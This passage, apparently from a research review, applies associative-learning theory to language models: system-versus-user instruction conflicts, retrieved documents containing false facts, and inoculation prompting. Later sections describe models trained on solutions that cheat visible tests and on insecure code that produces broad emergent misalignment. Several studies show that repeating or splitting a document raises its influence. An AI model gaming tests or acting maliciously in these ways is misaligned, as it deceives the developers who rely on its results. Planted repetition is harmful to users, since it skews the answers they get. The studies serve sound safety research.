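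Kariyappa and Suh also used models' written reasoning to sort failures into three kinds. A model could overlook an instruction, rank the instructions wrongly, or rank them correctly but not follow that ranking in its reply. In a test of formatting rules, Qwen3.6-35B mostly ranked the instructions wrongly when no other exchanges came between them. As the conversation grew, it increasingly overlooked the system instruction. Written reasoning is an incomplete record of how a model reaches an answer, but this pattern suggests that some failures have little to do with priority, since a model can't rank an instruction it has overlooked.

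Sometimes the ranking gives no answer because the conflicting instructions have equal authority. *Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum and colleagues, 2026) tested five small to mid-sized models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, by putting two opposed roles with equal authority in one system message, such as a risk-seeking and a risk-averse adviser. The models mentioned a conflict or tension in 96 percent of replies when asked whether the two roles were compatible, but in half of replies when doing ordinary tasks in those roles.

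In 45 percent of cases, the reply followed one role. Another 30 percent looked like compromises, but about a third of those leaned to one side. According to the language model that graded the replies, which role they favored depended on the pair. Almost no replies sided with a role that called for numbers and statistics over one that called for plain explanation. Since both roles had the same source, the models must have learned to favor some kinds of content in their earlier training.

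### Does the source win because of its position, role or label?

A system message usually comes first, has its own role markers and reads like a policy. Any of these could explain why a model does or doesn't follow it over a conflicting user message. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tried to separate their effects in *Position, Role or Label?*.

Laddha and colleagues wrote 1,080 scenarios with up to five instructions that no reply could satisfy together, such as five ways of capitalizing the names in a data file. The instructions came from the operator (the developer who runs the system), a configuration file, the user, a tool result and a note saved from an earlier session. The operator's instruction and the configuration file were both in the system message, and the researchers treated both as operator instructions. They tested 14 open-weight models from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss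 families, with 0.6 to 122 billion parameters. The Qwen models ran with and without written reasoning, which made 26 setups, and a program scored about 1.9 million replies.

In the largest experiment, the operator's line always came first, so its results can't separate the effect of source from that of position. A smaller experiment matched the positions and sent the operator's line either as a real system message or as the same text, with the same label, in a user message. For gpt-oss, the real system message was instead a developer message, which has the same role. The table gives the range within each family. The percentages count only replies that followed exactly one source, and differences are in percentage points.

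| Comparison | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of two lines wins, same message | 72–90% | 80–95% | 75–76% |
| First of two lines wins, separate messages | 25–48% | 23–63% | 53% |
| Operator's line wins when sent first | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63–76% |
| Effect of system role, operator first | −38 to −5 | −25 to −5 | +1 to +4 |
| Effect of system role, operator last | −17 to +3 | Not possible | +25 to +33 |
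| Effect of moving the system message last | +20 to +48 | Not possible | +12 to +20 |

Splitting two conflicting lines into separate messages, without changing their wording or order, made the models follow the first line less often, by 20 to 61 percentage points. Both Qwen families usually followed the user's line over the operator's, and they followed the operator's line less often when it was a real system message than when it was labeled text in a user message. The gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to rank developers above users, usually followed the operator's line. For these models, the advantage of a real role over a text label was clearest when the operator's line came last.

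That advantage also depended on the task. When the model had to call a tool or write a file, the real role lowered the operator's wins in all 26 setups, by 6 to 49 points. Layout might explain this, because these models' chat formats put tool descriptions in the system message. The operator's line sits beside those descriptions when it is in the system message, but comes after them when it is in a user message. The real role produced no clear drop in any setup for formatting tasks, which offered no tools for the task.

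Two further results make gpt-oss look less reliable than the table suggests. These models often took no action, and if those replies count as failures to follow the operator, the larger model followed the operator's instruction 51 percent of the time and the smaller one 35 percent. Placing each instruction inside realistic text, such as an operator prompt of about 200 words, lowered the rate of following the operator by another 15 to 30 percentage points.

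Written reasoning had mixed effects on how often the operator's instruction won. It raised the operator's wins at four of the five Qwen 3 sizes, by up to 13 points, but lowered them at five of the seven Qwen 3.5 sizes, also by up to 13. Reasoning helped more when the prompt gave each instruction a priority number. The largest Qwen 3.5 model followed those numbers in 76 percent of decided replies without reasoning and in 95 percent with it. The runs with reasoning also used different sampling settings, so reasoning may not account for the whole change. Still, reasoning seems to help models apply a ranking stated in the prompt more than one learned in training.

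How a model resolves conflicts between two instructions does not fully determine how it resolves conflicts among three or more. Laddha and colleagues give an example of two models that make the same choices, at the same rates, when any two of the instructions A, B and C conflict. Both models follow A over B half the time, and follow either one over C 70 percent of the time. When all three conflict, however, one model follows A in 50 percent of cases and B in 20 percent, while the other follows A in 20 percent and B in 50 percent.

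They therefore tested how well results from pairs of instructions could predict which instruction would win when three or five conflicted. Predictions based on the order of the instructions improved in every setup when they also included the position of the task itself. Adding the source of each instruction improved predictions for both gpt-oss models and in ten of 14 Qwen 3.5 setups, but in only three of ten Qwen 3 setups. For Qwen 3, order alone predicted the winner about as well as order and source together.

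### Can a model's internal activity show which side will win?

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in JSON and answering in plain English. Every model followed at least 94 percent of the instructions when there was no conflict. When there was a conflict, the share of replies that followed the system message ranged from 10 to 96 percent.

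To isolate the effect of the system message, they also put both instructions in the user message and measured how often models followed the first one. The table shows the share of responses that followed the system message in a conflict minus the share that followed the first instruction in this control.

| Pattern | Models | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| System message helps | Gemma-4-31B, gpt-oss-20b, Gemma-4-E4B | +0.45, +0.20, +0.19 |
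| Little effect | Gemma-3-27B, Gemma-4-E2B | +0.02, −0.03 |
| System message hurts | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-3.1-8B | −0.15, −0.26, −0.29 |

This comparison changes two things, because the control also puts both instructions in the same message. Laddha and colleagues found that splitting instructions between messages greatly weakens the first one, whatever its source. The negative differences could therefore come partly from the split, rather than from models giving system messages less authority. The positive differences are harder to explain this way, since the split should have reduced them.

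Balp-Straffon and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B, the model that followed the system message least often. The classifier used activity from just before the model began its reply to predict which side's instruction the model would follow. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy for each side) was 97 percent. A second classifier, given only which instructions conflicted, how their wording framed them and which side had which instruction, reached 80 percent. The results were similar for Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b.

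A model that is about to follow one side has to represent that choice somewhere, and the classifier could be detecting only that. Its success therefore does not show that the model represents the developer's authority. Some evidence suggests that the signal is specific to the category of conflict. In Qwen2.5-7B, classifiers trained on one category averaged 50 percent on the others, which is no better than chance, although a general signal of who has priority should have carried over.

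The researchers also tried to change which instruction the model followed. They trained a classifier on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for each of four conflicts, averaged the classifiers' directions, and shifted the layer 12 activations along that average. Among replies that were not broken or repetitive, the share that followed the system message rose from 0.132 to 0.530.

The four conflicts were between JSON and plain text, bulleted and numbered lists, past and present tense, and starting with "Hello" and starting with "Greetings". The researchers tested each one in both directions, and the method had a large effect in six of the eight cases but almost none in the other two. They did not try the method on the other 37 conflicts or on another model. The scoring for tense was also imperfect, since it counted at least one reply in the future tense as present.

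The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised compliance only to 0.156, so activity that predicts which instruction the model follows does not necessarily determine it. Similarly, for blocking, identifying a user's tag from a model's activity with a classifier would not show that the tag controls the reply.

### What would cue competition predict?

The closest data come from an experiment in which Laddha and colleagues had several sources support the same option. In some trials, two sources supported one option and a third supported another. In trials with more sources, two to four agreed. The researchers predicted how often the larger group's option should win by adding the strengths its members had shown in pairwise conflicts.

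The predictions of 68 or 69 percent were close to the actual results of 66 to 75 percent. The larger group did clearly better than predicted in 13 of the 26 setups and clearly worse in two. So a source that repeated another's request usually added about as much influence as expected, or slightly more.

This counts against the simple idea that a redundant instruction has no effect. It is not evidence against blocking, because each source stated its request in full and the model had nothing to learn about it. Blocking would require a cue whose meaning the model must learn from examples, such as the tag "#velm". If a developer's rule already accounts for the short answers in those examples, the tag should have little effect on answer length. Overshadowing predicts a smaller reduction in the tag's effect when no rule covers the billing questions but the topic and the tag predict short answers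 equally well.

A source may also lose conflicts because models follow it less often even when nothing opposes it. Laddha and colleagues tested each instruction without a conflicting one, and the models followed it more often when it came from the user than when it came from a tool, by up to 25 points. Part of the user's advantage over tools in conflicts was therefore present without a conflict.

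### A proposed experiment with four arms

This proposed design adapts Kelly and Ludvig's experiment, in which a written description produced blocking in people. Each prompt has a developer's rule in the system message, followed by 16 earlier questions and answers. Eight of the answers are one sentence long, and the other eight are several paragraphs. Unless noted otherwise in the table, the questions with long answers have no tag and cover eight different topics, none of which is billing or refunds.

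| Arm | Developer's rule | Earlier questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant rule | Answer billing questions in one sentence | Eight tagged billing questions get short answers |
| Unrelated rule | Answer refund questions in one sentence | The same as with the redundant rule |
| Useful tag only | Answer refund questions in one sentence | Eight tagged billing questions get short answers, and eight untagged ones get long answers |
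| Uninformative tag | Answer refund questions in one sentence | Eight billing questions get short answers, and the tag appears on half of these and half of the others |

At the end, the user includes the tag in a question about a new topic that no rule covers, such as opening hours. The developer's rule has to stay in the prompt during this test. The earlier exchanges are still there, and without the rule the model would read them as if it had never existed.

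Blocking would appear as fewer short answers with the redundant rule than with the unrelated one. The earlier exchanges in those two arms are identical, so simple copying from them can't produce a difference. More short answers when only the tag is useful would indicate something close to overshadowing. A strict test of overshadowing would train the tag alone, which isn't possible here because every question has a topic. The arm with the uninformative tag shows how often the model answers briefly when it has no reason to rely on the tag. If the model answers briefly no more often than that in the arm with the unrelated rule, it has learned nothing about the tag that a redundant rule could block, which was Soto's objection to three of the rat experiments.

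The theories from the allergy puzzle make the following predictions about the tag. The Rescorla-Wagner predictions assume that the developer's rule counts as much as eight earlier examples, and the Bayesian predictions assume that the rule makes it certain that the billing topic causes short answers. ΔP is the share of answers that are short when the tag is present minus the share when it is absent. The numbers can be compared only within a column.

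| Arm | ΔP | Rescorla-Wagner, rate 0.3 | Bayesian, prior 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant rule | 1 | 0.03 | 1/2 |
| Unrelated rule | 1 | 0.50 | 2/3 |
| Useful tag only | 1 | 0.78 | 1 |
| Uninformative tag | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |

The last two Rescorla-Wagner figures depend on the order of the questions, which here alternate between kinds. The theory that a learner only counts pairings predicts no difference among the first three arms, while the other two theories predict both blocking and a loss like overshadowing.

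Each prompt also needs a version in which the final question has no tag, because a rule about short answers might make the model answer everything more briefly, whether or not the tag is present. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, found a similar problem in 13 models. Changes to the system message mostly made the models more or less likely to refuse in general and had less effect on how well they distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones. The measure of control should therefore be the share of short answers with the tag minus the share without it. The experimenter would also need to rotate the topics and use many invented tags.

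### Could trained priority rules explain the results instead?

A trained ranking of sources explains plain conflicts better than associative learning within the prompt does. Each instruction usually appears once, so the model has no series of examples in which one cue could reduce what it learns about another. OpenAI's training on conflicts changed which source the model followed, and gpt-oss follows an instruction more often in the developer role than in the user role at the same position, as its training would suggest. But the ranking does not explain why models so often follow the first of two conflicting lines in one message, or why eight unrelated exchanges can make Gemma stop replying in English. Some of what conflict tests measure comes from position and missed instructions.

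A ranking predicts much less about redundant instructions than about conflicting ones. Wallace and colleagues rewarded the same reply wherever the pieces of a compatible request appeared, so this training doesn't teach the model to give one source more weight than another. In the proposed test, no rule covers opening hours and nothing conflicts with the tag, so the ranking alone predicts the same result for the redundant and unrelated rules.

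A ranking could still affect blocking indirectly, if the model treats a developer's statement as more reliable than a user's. A redundant rule should then block more when it comes from the developer, just as an allergist's statement should block more than a neighbor's guess. The experimenter could test this by repeating all four arms with the rule in a user message, but the difference could be so small that detecting it would take many runs.

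Comparing models that rank sources differently would show more clearly whether authority contributes to blocking. If it does, blocking in gpt-oss should be stronger when the rule comes from the developer. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message in only 10 percent of conflicts, so if a redundant rule in its system message still blocked learning about the tag, the developer's authority would be an unlikely explanation.

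## How do retrieved documents compete for influence over an answer?

The documents a chatbot retrieves influence its answer through the facts they state, apart from any commands a stranger has planted in them. These documents often repeat or contradict one another, and one that repeats another is the closest everyday case of a redundant cue. One study applied the Rescorla-Wagner equation to mixtures of good and bad documents, but its final version of the equation lacks the part that produces cue competition.

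### One falsehood among twenty documents

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Engineering for Trustworthiness*, built a test set of about 7,600 questions and 45,300 short text segments. Some segments are accurate, and others contain fake news, false facts, hate speech or private details. One question asks for Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue. The bad segments state that it is English, while the accurate ones describe her as a French actress born in Bordeaux.

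GPT-4o wrote the questions and the reference answers. It also graded the models' answers for agreement with the reference and for the absence of bad content. Each answer's quality score, out of 100, is the average of the two grades.

In the main test, each prompt had 20 segments, and the share of bad ones rose from 0 to 95 percent in steps of five. Wang and colleagues rotated the segments through all the positions so that any advantage of early or late positions would average out. Adding one fake-news item to twenty accurate ones lowered the quality of GPT-4o's answers by 23 percent. The table gives the scores for three much smaller models, and for two models that had to write a function using code blocks, some of which contained bugs.

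| Model | No bad items | 5% bad | 50% bad | 95% bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 74.1 | 61.9 | 55.2 | 47.8 |
| Phi-2 | 72.1 | 66.0 | 64.2 | 52.5 |
| Llama 3.2 | 74.0 | 67.0 | 66.0 | 66.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (code) | 100 | 90 | 65 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B (code) | 97 | 95 | 87 | 76 |

Qwen2 lost 12 points with the first bad segment and another 14 over the next 18. Llama 3.2 lost 7 points at the first step and almost nothing after that. Wang and colleagues see the same curve in the coding results, but those results fit it poorly. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 10 points at the first step and then declined at a fairly steady rate, while Qwen2.5-Coder lost only 2 points at the first step and 10 at the second.

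### Where the competition drops out of the equation

To explain the steep first loss, Wang and colleagues start from this version of the Rescorla-Wagner equation:

ΔVᵢ = αᵢβ(λ − Vᵢ − γ × the sum of all other V)

Here Vᵢ is the probability that the model bases its output on documents of type i. The number γ sets how much the other cues reduce the prediction error. This is the ordinary Rescorla-Wagner equation when γ is 1, but when γ is 0, each cue has its own error and the equation predicts no blocking.

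They then assume that the probabilities add up to one and that λ is also one. The sum of all other V is therefore 1 − Vᵢ, and the part in brackets becomes 1 − Vᵢ − γ(1 − Vᵢ), which equals (1 − γ)(1 − Vᵢ). The result should be:

ΔVᵢ = αᵢβ(1 − γ)(1 − Vᵢ)

The paper instead prints αᵢβ/(1 − γ) in front of (1 − Vᵢ), so it divides by 1 − γ where it should multiply.

| γ | Correct factor, 1 − γ | Printed factor, 1/(1 − γ) |
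|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | Undefined |

At γ = 1, which the paper gives as the usual setting, the correct version predicts no change, as the Rescorla-Wagner equation should when the cues together already fully predict the outcome. The printed version reverses the effect of γ, so more competition makes each document more influential.

The slip probably had little effect on the fitted curves. Wang and colleagues estimated the constants from the models' answers, and the terms multiplying (1 − Vᵢ) act as a single constant, k, which can take whatever value fits best. But this reduces the equation to ΔV = k(1 − V), the older rule that Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller published in 1951, in which a cue's error depends only on its own strength. DevComPsy's *Example 1*, a software tutorial on modeling blocking, uses that rule as its "bad" model and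 Rescorla and Wagner's as its good one.

Some competition remains because whenever one probability rises, Wang and colleagues shrink the others to keep the total at one. Any set of numbers with a fixed total involves this kind of competition. In the test used to fit the curves, the models read advertisements for two car rental companies and were instructed to state the probability of choosing each, with the two adding up to 1.

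The fitted curve shows diminishing returns, but much simpler processes produce exactly the same curve. Suppose every false segment has a 20 percent chance of getting into the answer, whatever else is in the prompt. The chance that at least one gets in is then 20 percent with one false segment, 36 percent with two, 49 percent with three and 67 percent with five. The equation ΔV = 0.2(1 − V) gives the same values, even though this example involves no learning or competition. The way the prompts were made could also flatten the curve. Wang and colleagues describe creating extra bad segments by rewording existing ones or changing the source, so a tenth bad segment may have added little new information.

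The rule also gives inconsistent results for a list of fixed length, where adding an advertisement for one company means removing one for the other. With k at 0.1, replacing ten of 20 advertisements for company Y with advertisements for company X raises X's probability from 0 to 0.65. But starting with 20 advertisements for X and replacing ten with advertisements for Y leaves X at 0.35 and Y at 0.65, although both lists end up with ten of each.

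The experiment doesn't test cue competition, because it has no phase in which a model learns about one cue before a second joins it, and no test of the second cue alone. A version of Kamin's design for documents could use the source site as the first cue and a badge as the second. The prompt would list past documents and whether each turned out to be accurate. In the blocking prompt, eight accurate documents come from site A, followed by eight more from site A that carry a blue badge. In the control prompt, the first eight come from site C instead. Both lists also include inaccurate documents from other sites, without badges. Each prompt ends with two documents from new sites that disagree, only one of which has the badge. If the badge has less influence on the answer in the blocking prompt than in the control, site A's good record has blocked learning about the badge.

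The data establish that a single false segment can noticeably damage an answer even when accurate segments greatly outnumber it, and that its position is not the reason. Wang and colleagues conclude that models favor whatever information is rarer in the prompt. A simpler explanation is that the false segment often answers the question more directly. The false segment "Darrieux's mother tongue is English" gives an answer, whereas the accurate "Darrieux was a French actress" requires an inference. If rarity were the reason, one accurate segment among false ones should help about as much as one false segment among accurate ones hurts. Testing this requires a prompt with only false segments, but the results stop at 95 percent false. Going from one accurate segment to two raised quality by 1.2 points in Qwen2, 2.5 in Llama 3.2 and not at all in Phi-2.

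### Training a model to set bad documents aside

The remedy, called RW-Steering, takes only one lesson from the equation, that a few bad segments can cause most of the harm. Wang and colleagues trained small models to begin a reply by listing the reliable segments, then answer using only those. They added training examples with no more than three bad segments, in varying positions, because a model that screens documents will usually miss some bad ones.

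The best model's answers improved by an average of 39.8 percent, in relative terms, across the different mixtures. Qwen2's published scores average 56 before training and 76 after it, while Llama 3.2's average 68 before and 75 after. After training, quality hardly depended on the share of bad segments. Ordinary fine-tuning on good answers did about as well when the mixture stayed the same, but it failed when the mixture changed. Training a model only to recognize bad segments was also not enough, because models often used segments they could identify as bad.

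Part of the improvement may be due to the grader, GPT-4o. People also scored some of Gemma 2's answers. RW-Steering raised the score for keeping bad content out of the answer from 55 to 86 by GPT-4o's grades, but only from 70 to 80 by the human grades. All the retrained models had fewer than 3 billion parameters, and they and GPT-4o date from 2023 and 2024, so the size of these effects is weak evidence about current models.

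### Stated sources and prior knowledge

When two documents disagree, a model could favor the one from the better source. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested this with 13 open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Each prompt contained two tables about an invented person, building or event that differed in one fact, such as a date of birth. The researchers measured how much the probability of each answer changed when they attributed the tables to invented sources. They also showed the tables in both orders, which matters because many models favor the first passage.

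The models generally preferred information from government agencies to information from newspapers, and 11 of the 13 preferred both to information from private individuals and social media accounts. They also favored newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. Most models seldom chose "Can't be answered" when that was an option, although nothing in the tables could settle the disagreement.

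Other differences between documents can easily outweigh the source. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026), Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman describe an earlier study by Wan and colleagues of conflicting real web pages. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means adding retrieved documents to a prompt.) Models in that study mostly followed the page most relevant to the question and largely ignored signs of credibility. This is compatible with Schuster and colleagues' finding, because their tables were equally relevant and differed in little except the source.

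Invented facts also remove the influence of what the model already knows. To preserve that influence, Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, collected 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, with about nine web documents for each. Across ten Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, larger models changed their answers less in response to documents. By the fitted trend, a model with 70 billion parameters would shift its probabilities only about a third less than one with 1 billion. Naphade also reports that an 8-billion-parameter model was about ten times as changeable as Llama 3.1 70B, but that figure seems to compare average answers before and after reading, so shifts toward "yes" and "no" would have canceled out.

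A false document is more persuasive when it agrees with a mistake the model was already inclined to make. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models adopted errors matching their own candidate answers more often than equally frequent errors that did not. It notes that tests with arbitrary wrong answers can miss this danger. Prior knowledge can therefore make a model either more or less receptive to a document, so the badge experiment would need invented facts, just as the allergy puzzle needs invented foods.

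### Does a second copy add influence?

A good reader would give a copy much less weight than independent confirmation. Suppose two answers are equally likely at first, every source is right 80 percent of the time, and one document supports each answer. Each answer then has a probability of 50 percent. A second, independent source for the first answer raises its probability to 80 percent, but a copy of the document that already supports it should leave the probability at 50 percent.

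Schuster and colleagues made this comparison by setting a government table against social media information, which they presented in three ways. The table below shows how much each presentation shifted the models' preferences, on average, compared with a single social media source.

| Information from social media | Shift in preference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The same table twice, from one account | 30 |
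| The same table twice, from two accounts | 34 |
| One table, attributed to two accounts | 6 |

Repeating a table from one account was enough to make the models favor that table over the government's. Using a second account added only about four points to the effect of repetition, and six points when there was no repetition. The models therefore responded mostly to the second copy of the text and hardly at all to the second source. Telling them to assess the sources and disregard "simple repetition" helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preference.

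Even a document's layout can change its influence on an answer. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) presented the same 160 words from one document, in the same order, either as one record or as four records of 40 words. Splitting the text raised its influence by 10 to 33 percentage points in four models with up to 8 billion parameters. In seven of eight comparisons, this was a larger gain than the one from lengthening a single record from 40 words to 160. Merging four separate sources into one record lowered their influence by 9 to 32 points. A website that spreads one claim over several pages could gain influence in the same way.

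Most of the effect of repetition can come from the second copy. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt gave a country the wrong capital. With two copies of the false statement, Pythia models of every size followed it in 85 to 97 percent of cases, and four or eight copies added little. These models are old, and the smallest may have just copied a nearby name, since its answers hardly changed when the statement was reworded to deny that the city was the capital. The same change reduced the largest model's choice of that city by 42 points.

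People also tend to believe a statement more after hearing it twice, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. According to *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026), Griffin and colleagues found the same effect in a GPT-3 model in 2023. Repeated statements got higher ratings for truth but not for interest or importance, so repetition did not simply raise every rating. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) links the problem to correlation neglect, the human tendency to treat reports that share a source as independent.

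Naphade's results suggest that repetition can influence a model's answer more than independent support. The models read growing sets of documents that all opposed their initial answer. Each set contained either different web pages or paraphrases of one page.

| Model | Changed its answer: different pages | Changed its answer: paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% |
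| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

This comparison favors the paraphrases in two ways. The questions had fewer than five pages per side on average, while a prompt could hold up to ten documents, so the paraphrases may have had more chances to change the answer. They may also have been clearer than the original pages, because a language model wrote them. When a model changed its answer, it took an average of 1.3 to 1.5 different pages, compared with 1.7 to 2.2 paraphrases. If the prompt already contained one page for each side, paraphrases had much less effect, and Llama 3.1 70B responded more to different pages than to them.

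When retrieved documents agree, repeating one of them seems to add almost nothing. Ross and colleagues asked four models with 1 to 12 billion parameters about invented events, using up to five documents that all supported the correct answer. Extra copies or paraphrases of one document did not significantly improve accuracy. Documents of different kinds, such as a news story and a blog post about the same event, improved it by 17 to 47 percent. This improvement remained when none of the documents contained the answer's exact wording, so it did not depend on one of them stating the answer more plainly.

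The different outcome measures explain part of the contrast with the other studies. A copy can raise a model's confidence without changing whether its answer is correct, and when the prompt contains no rival answer, there is nothing for the copy to outweigh. If a small model fails to find the answer in one document, a copy presents the same difficulty, while a differently worded document gives the model another chance, even if a strong reader would find that document redundant.

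A learner that discounted redundant cues would give a copied document little weight, whether or not the documents disagreed. In the conflict tests, the models behaved more like a learner that counts pairings. As with repeated instructions, this result doesn't rule out blocking, because each document states its answer outright. But it makes it unlikely that models discount redundant text by default.

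Language models can learn to give less weight to repetition. Schuster and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B so that, when a table was repeated, it gave the answer the original model had given without the repetition. In a test of government tables against unattributed ones, this training and an instruction to consider the sources together reduced the effect of repetition by 79 percent, and the model kept 72.5 percent of its original preference for government tables. The training examples included no government or social media sources.

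## Can a prompt used in training take the credit for a behavior?

In most of the experiments so far, a prompt could affect only the answers that followed it, because the model's weights stayed fixed. During fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, a prompt can also affect how the weights change.

Suppose a company wants to teach a model to write better code, but many of its example solutions pass the tests by cheating. In inoculation prompting, the company adds an instruction to cheat to every training prompt and leaves it out once the model is in use. The model then cheats less than if it had been trained on the same solutions without the instruction. Two teams published this method in October 2025.

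In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 2,000 solutions to short math problems, all written in Spanish and capital letters. The copies differed only in the instruction that came with the solutions. The table shows how each copy replied after training to a neutral prompt that asked for concise answers.

| Instruction during training | English in capitals | Spanish in ordinary letters |
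|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2% | 0% |
| Always respond in Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Always use capitals | 0% | 96% |

The copy with the neutral instruction learned both habits. The other two mostly learned only the habit that their instruction did not mention, although no training answer showed that habit alone. The size of the effect depended on the test prompt, and the 75 percent fell to 35 percent when the prompt did not ask for concise answers.

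In the other paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen 2 7B, a base model, programming problems that each came with one visible test. Every training solution cheated by returning the exact value the test expected. The researchers added instructions to care only about the visible test, and later checked the model's code with two hidden tests as well. Across five training runs, the model solved more problems correctly after training with two of the four instructions than it had before training. Presumably it still learned how to format and write code from the cheating solutions. Four unrelated instructions, such as a ban on the language C#, worked much less well.

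### Dividing the credit between two weights

These results make sense if the instruction competes with the model's general tendency toward the behavior. Both are present in every training example, like two cues in a compound. If the instruction already produces the behavior, little error remains, so training hardly changes the general tendency. Both teams propose a similar mechanism, in which the instruction reduces the pressure on the model to change in general.

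Two weights are enough to show how this works. Let g be the general tendency, which always counts, and let p be the effect of the instruction, which counts only when the instruction is in the prompt. During training the behavior has a strength of g + p, and the training answers call for a strength of 1. Gradient descent on the squared error changes both weights by the same amount:

change in g = change in p = rate × (1 − g − p)

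This is the Rescorla-Wagner equation with the instruction and the general tendency as its two cues. When the instruction is absent at test, the behavior depends only on g, the general tendency.

Suppose g starts at 0 and the instruction's weight, p, starts at 0.8, which leaves an error of 0.2. With a rate of 0.25, each weight gains 0.05 on the first step and 0.025 on the second. Eventually g reaches 0.1 and p reaches 0.9. Without any instruction, g would reach 1 because it would have to produce the whole behavior.

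An arbitrary sentence would also take some of the credit, through overshadowing. It has no effect at first, so both weights start at 0, and each rises to 0.5 to correct an error of 1. The last column of the table shows what happens if p is fixed and g has to correct all of the remaining error.

| Added to the training prompts | Strength with it before training | Final g if both weights learn | Final g if only g learns |
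|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Arbitrary sentence | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Weak instruction | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Strong instruction | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Fully effective instruction | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In both columns, instructions that produce more of the behavior before training should give more protection. Wichers and colleagues found this correlation in four settings, with values from 0.57 to 0.90. They also derived a similar formula, in which training changes the behavior shown without the instruction by k times the error that the instruction leaves. In the table, k is 0.5 if both weights learn and 1 if only g learns. In a small test with GPT-4.1 mini, using traits such as playfulness and brevity, k was usually close to 1. So the instructions in that test seem to have protected the model through what they already predicted, and to have gained little credit during training.

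Qwen 2 does not fit that pattern. None of the instructions made it cheat before training, yet they still protected it. If only g could learn, the instructions would have had no effect. Perhaps the model began to follow them early in training, and they took credit as they gained strength. In preliminary results, longer training weakened the protection. The two-weight example doesn't explain this either, because g should stop rising once the error is gone.

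### Does the instruction change what the behavior means?

Another account starts from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow fault makes a model misbehave much more widely. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researchers who discovered this effect did not see it when the training prompts requested the same code for teaching purposes. Those researchers suggested that a legitimate request explains the code without bad intent, so training on it does not make the model malicious.

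Some of the evidence doesn't fit this account well. Tan and colleagues nearly eliminated emergent misalignment with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", which doesn't make insecure code look innocent. The account also doesn't easily extend to Spanish or capital letters, which are neither innocent nor guilty. The teaching requests did not remove the problem entirely, either. When Dubiński and colleagues put their test questions in a similar classroom setting, GPT-4.1 models trained on those requests gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time.

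A member of one of the original teams also came to doubt the idea. In the discussion under *Inoculation prompting*, the joint announcement of the two papers, this researcher recalls first expecting the method to work by making the instructions agree with the behavior. The researcher now thinks it works mainly by making the model behave worse than the training data, so that training does not strengthen a cheating persona.

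Some evidence favors a role for meaning. Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that presented answering wrongly as a kind of game. When they restored that instruction after training, the model gave misaligned answers to other questions 6.3 percent of the time. The rate was 3.1 percent when the training answers included written reasoning, which typically noted that the user wanted a wrong answer. The reasoning gives a harmless explanation for the wrong answer, but it also makes that answer easier to predict, so a smaller prediction error during training could also explain the result.

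### Does the model tie what it learns to any fixed prompt?

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, propose that a model can tie a new trait to whatever prompt was present in training, even an unrelated one. They call this conditionalization. In a test without that prompt, the model would then seem to have hardly learned the trait.

In one of the seven setups, researchers trained a model on answers that were both French and playful, and wanted it to learn only the French. Irrelevant sentences in the training prompts partly or fully suppressed some traits. A fixed instruction to be playful suppressed the French as well as the playfulness. The researchers then replaced that instruction with thousands of rewordings, so that the model could not tie what it learned to one exact sentence. Most of the French came back, and playfulness rose only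 slightly.

The two-weight example predicts this pattern. Rewording the instruction preserves what it already predicts but makes it hard for any one sentence to gain its own weight, so the model moves from the table's third column toward the last. The playful instruction does not predict French, so French rises from 0.5 toward 1. If the instruction strongly predicts playfulness, playfulness rises only from 0.1 toward 0.2. Conditionalization would then be a fixed sentence overshadowing the general tendency, and both conditionalization and inoculation would follow from a shared prediction error.

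How much of the effect depends on a prompt's exact wording rather than its meaning varies a lot. With insecure code, rewording the prompt removed the reduction in emergent misalignment altogether, which suggests that most of the reduction came from the fixed wording. But in Riché and Warncke's version of the Spanish and capitals experiment, irrelevant prompts made both habits spread more instead of suppressing them. Tan and colleagues likewise found that a meaningless string of characters gave no protection against emergent misalignment. Each of Riché and Warncke's results comes from a single training run, so some of these differences may be noise.

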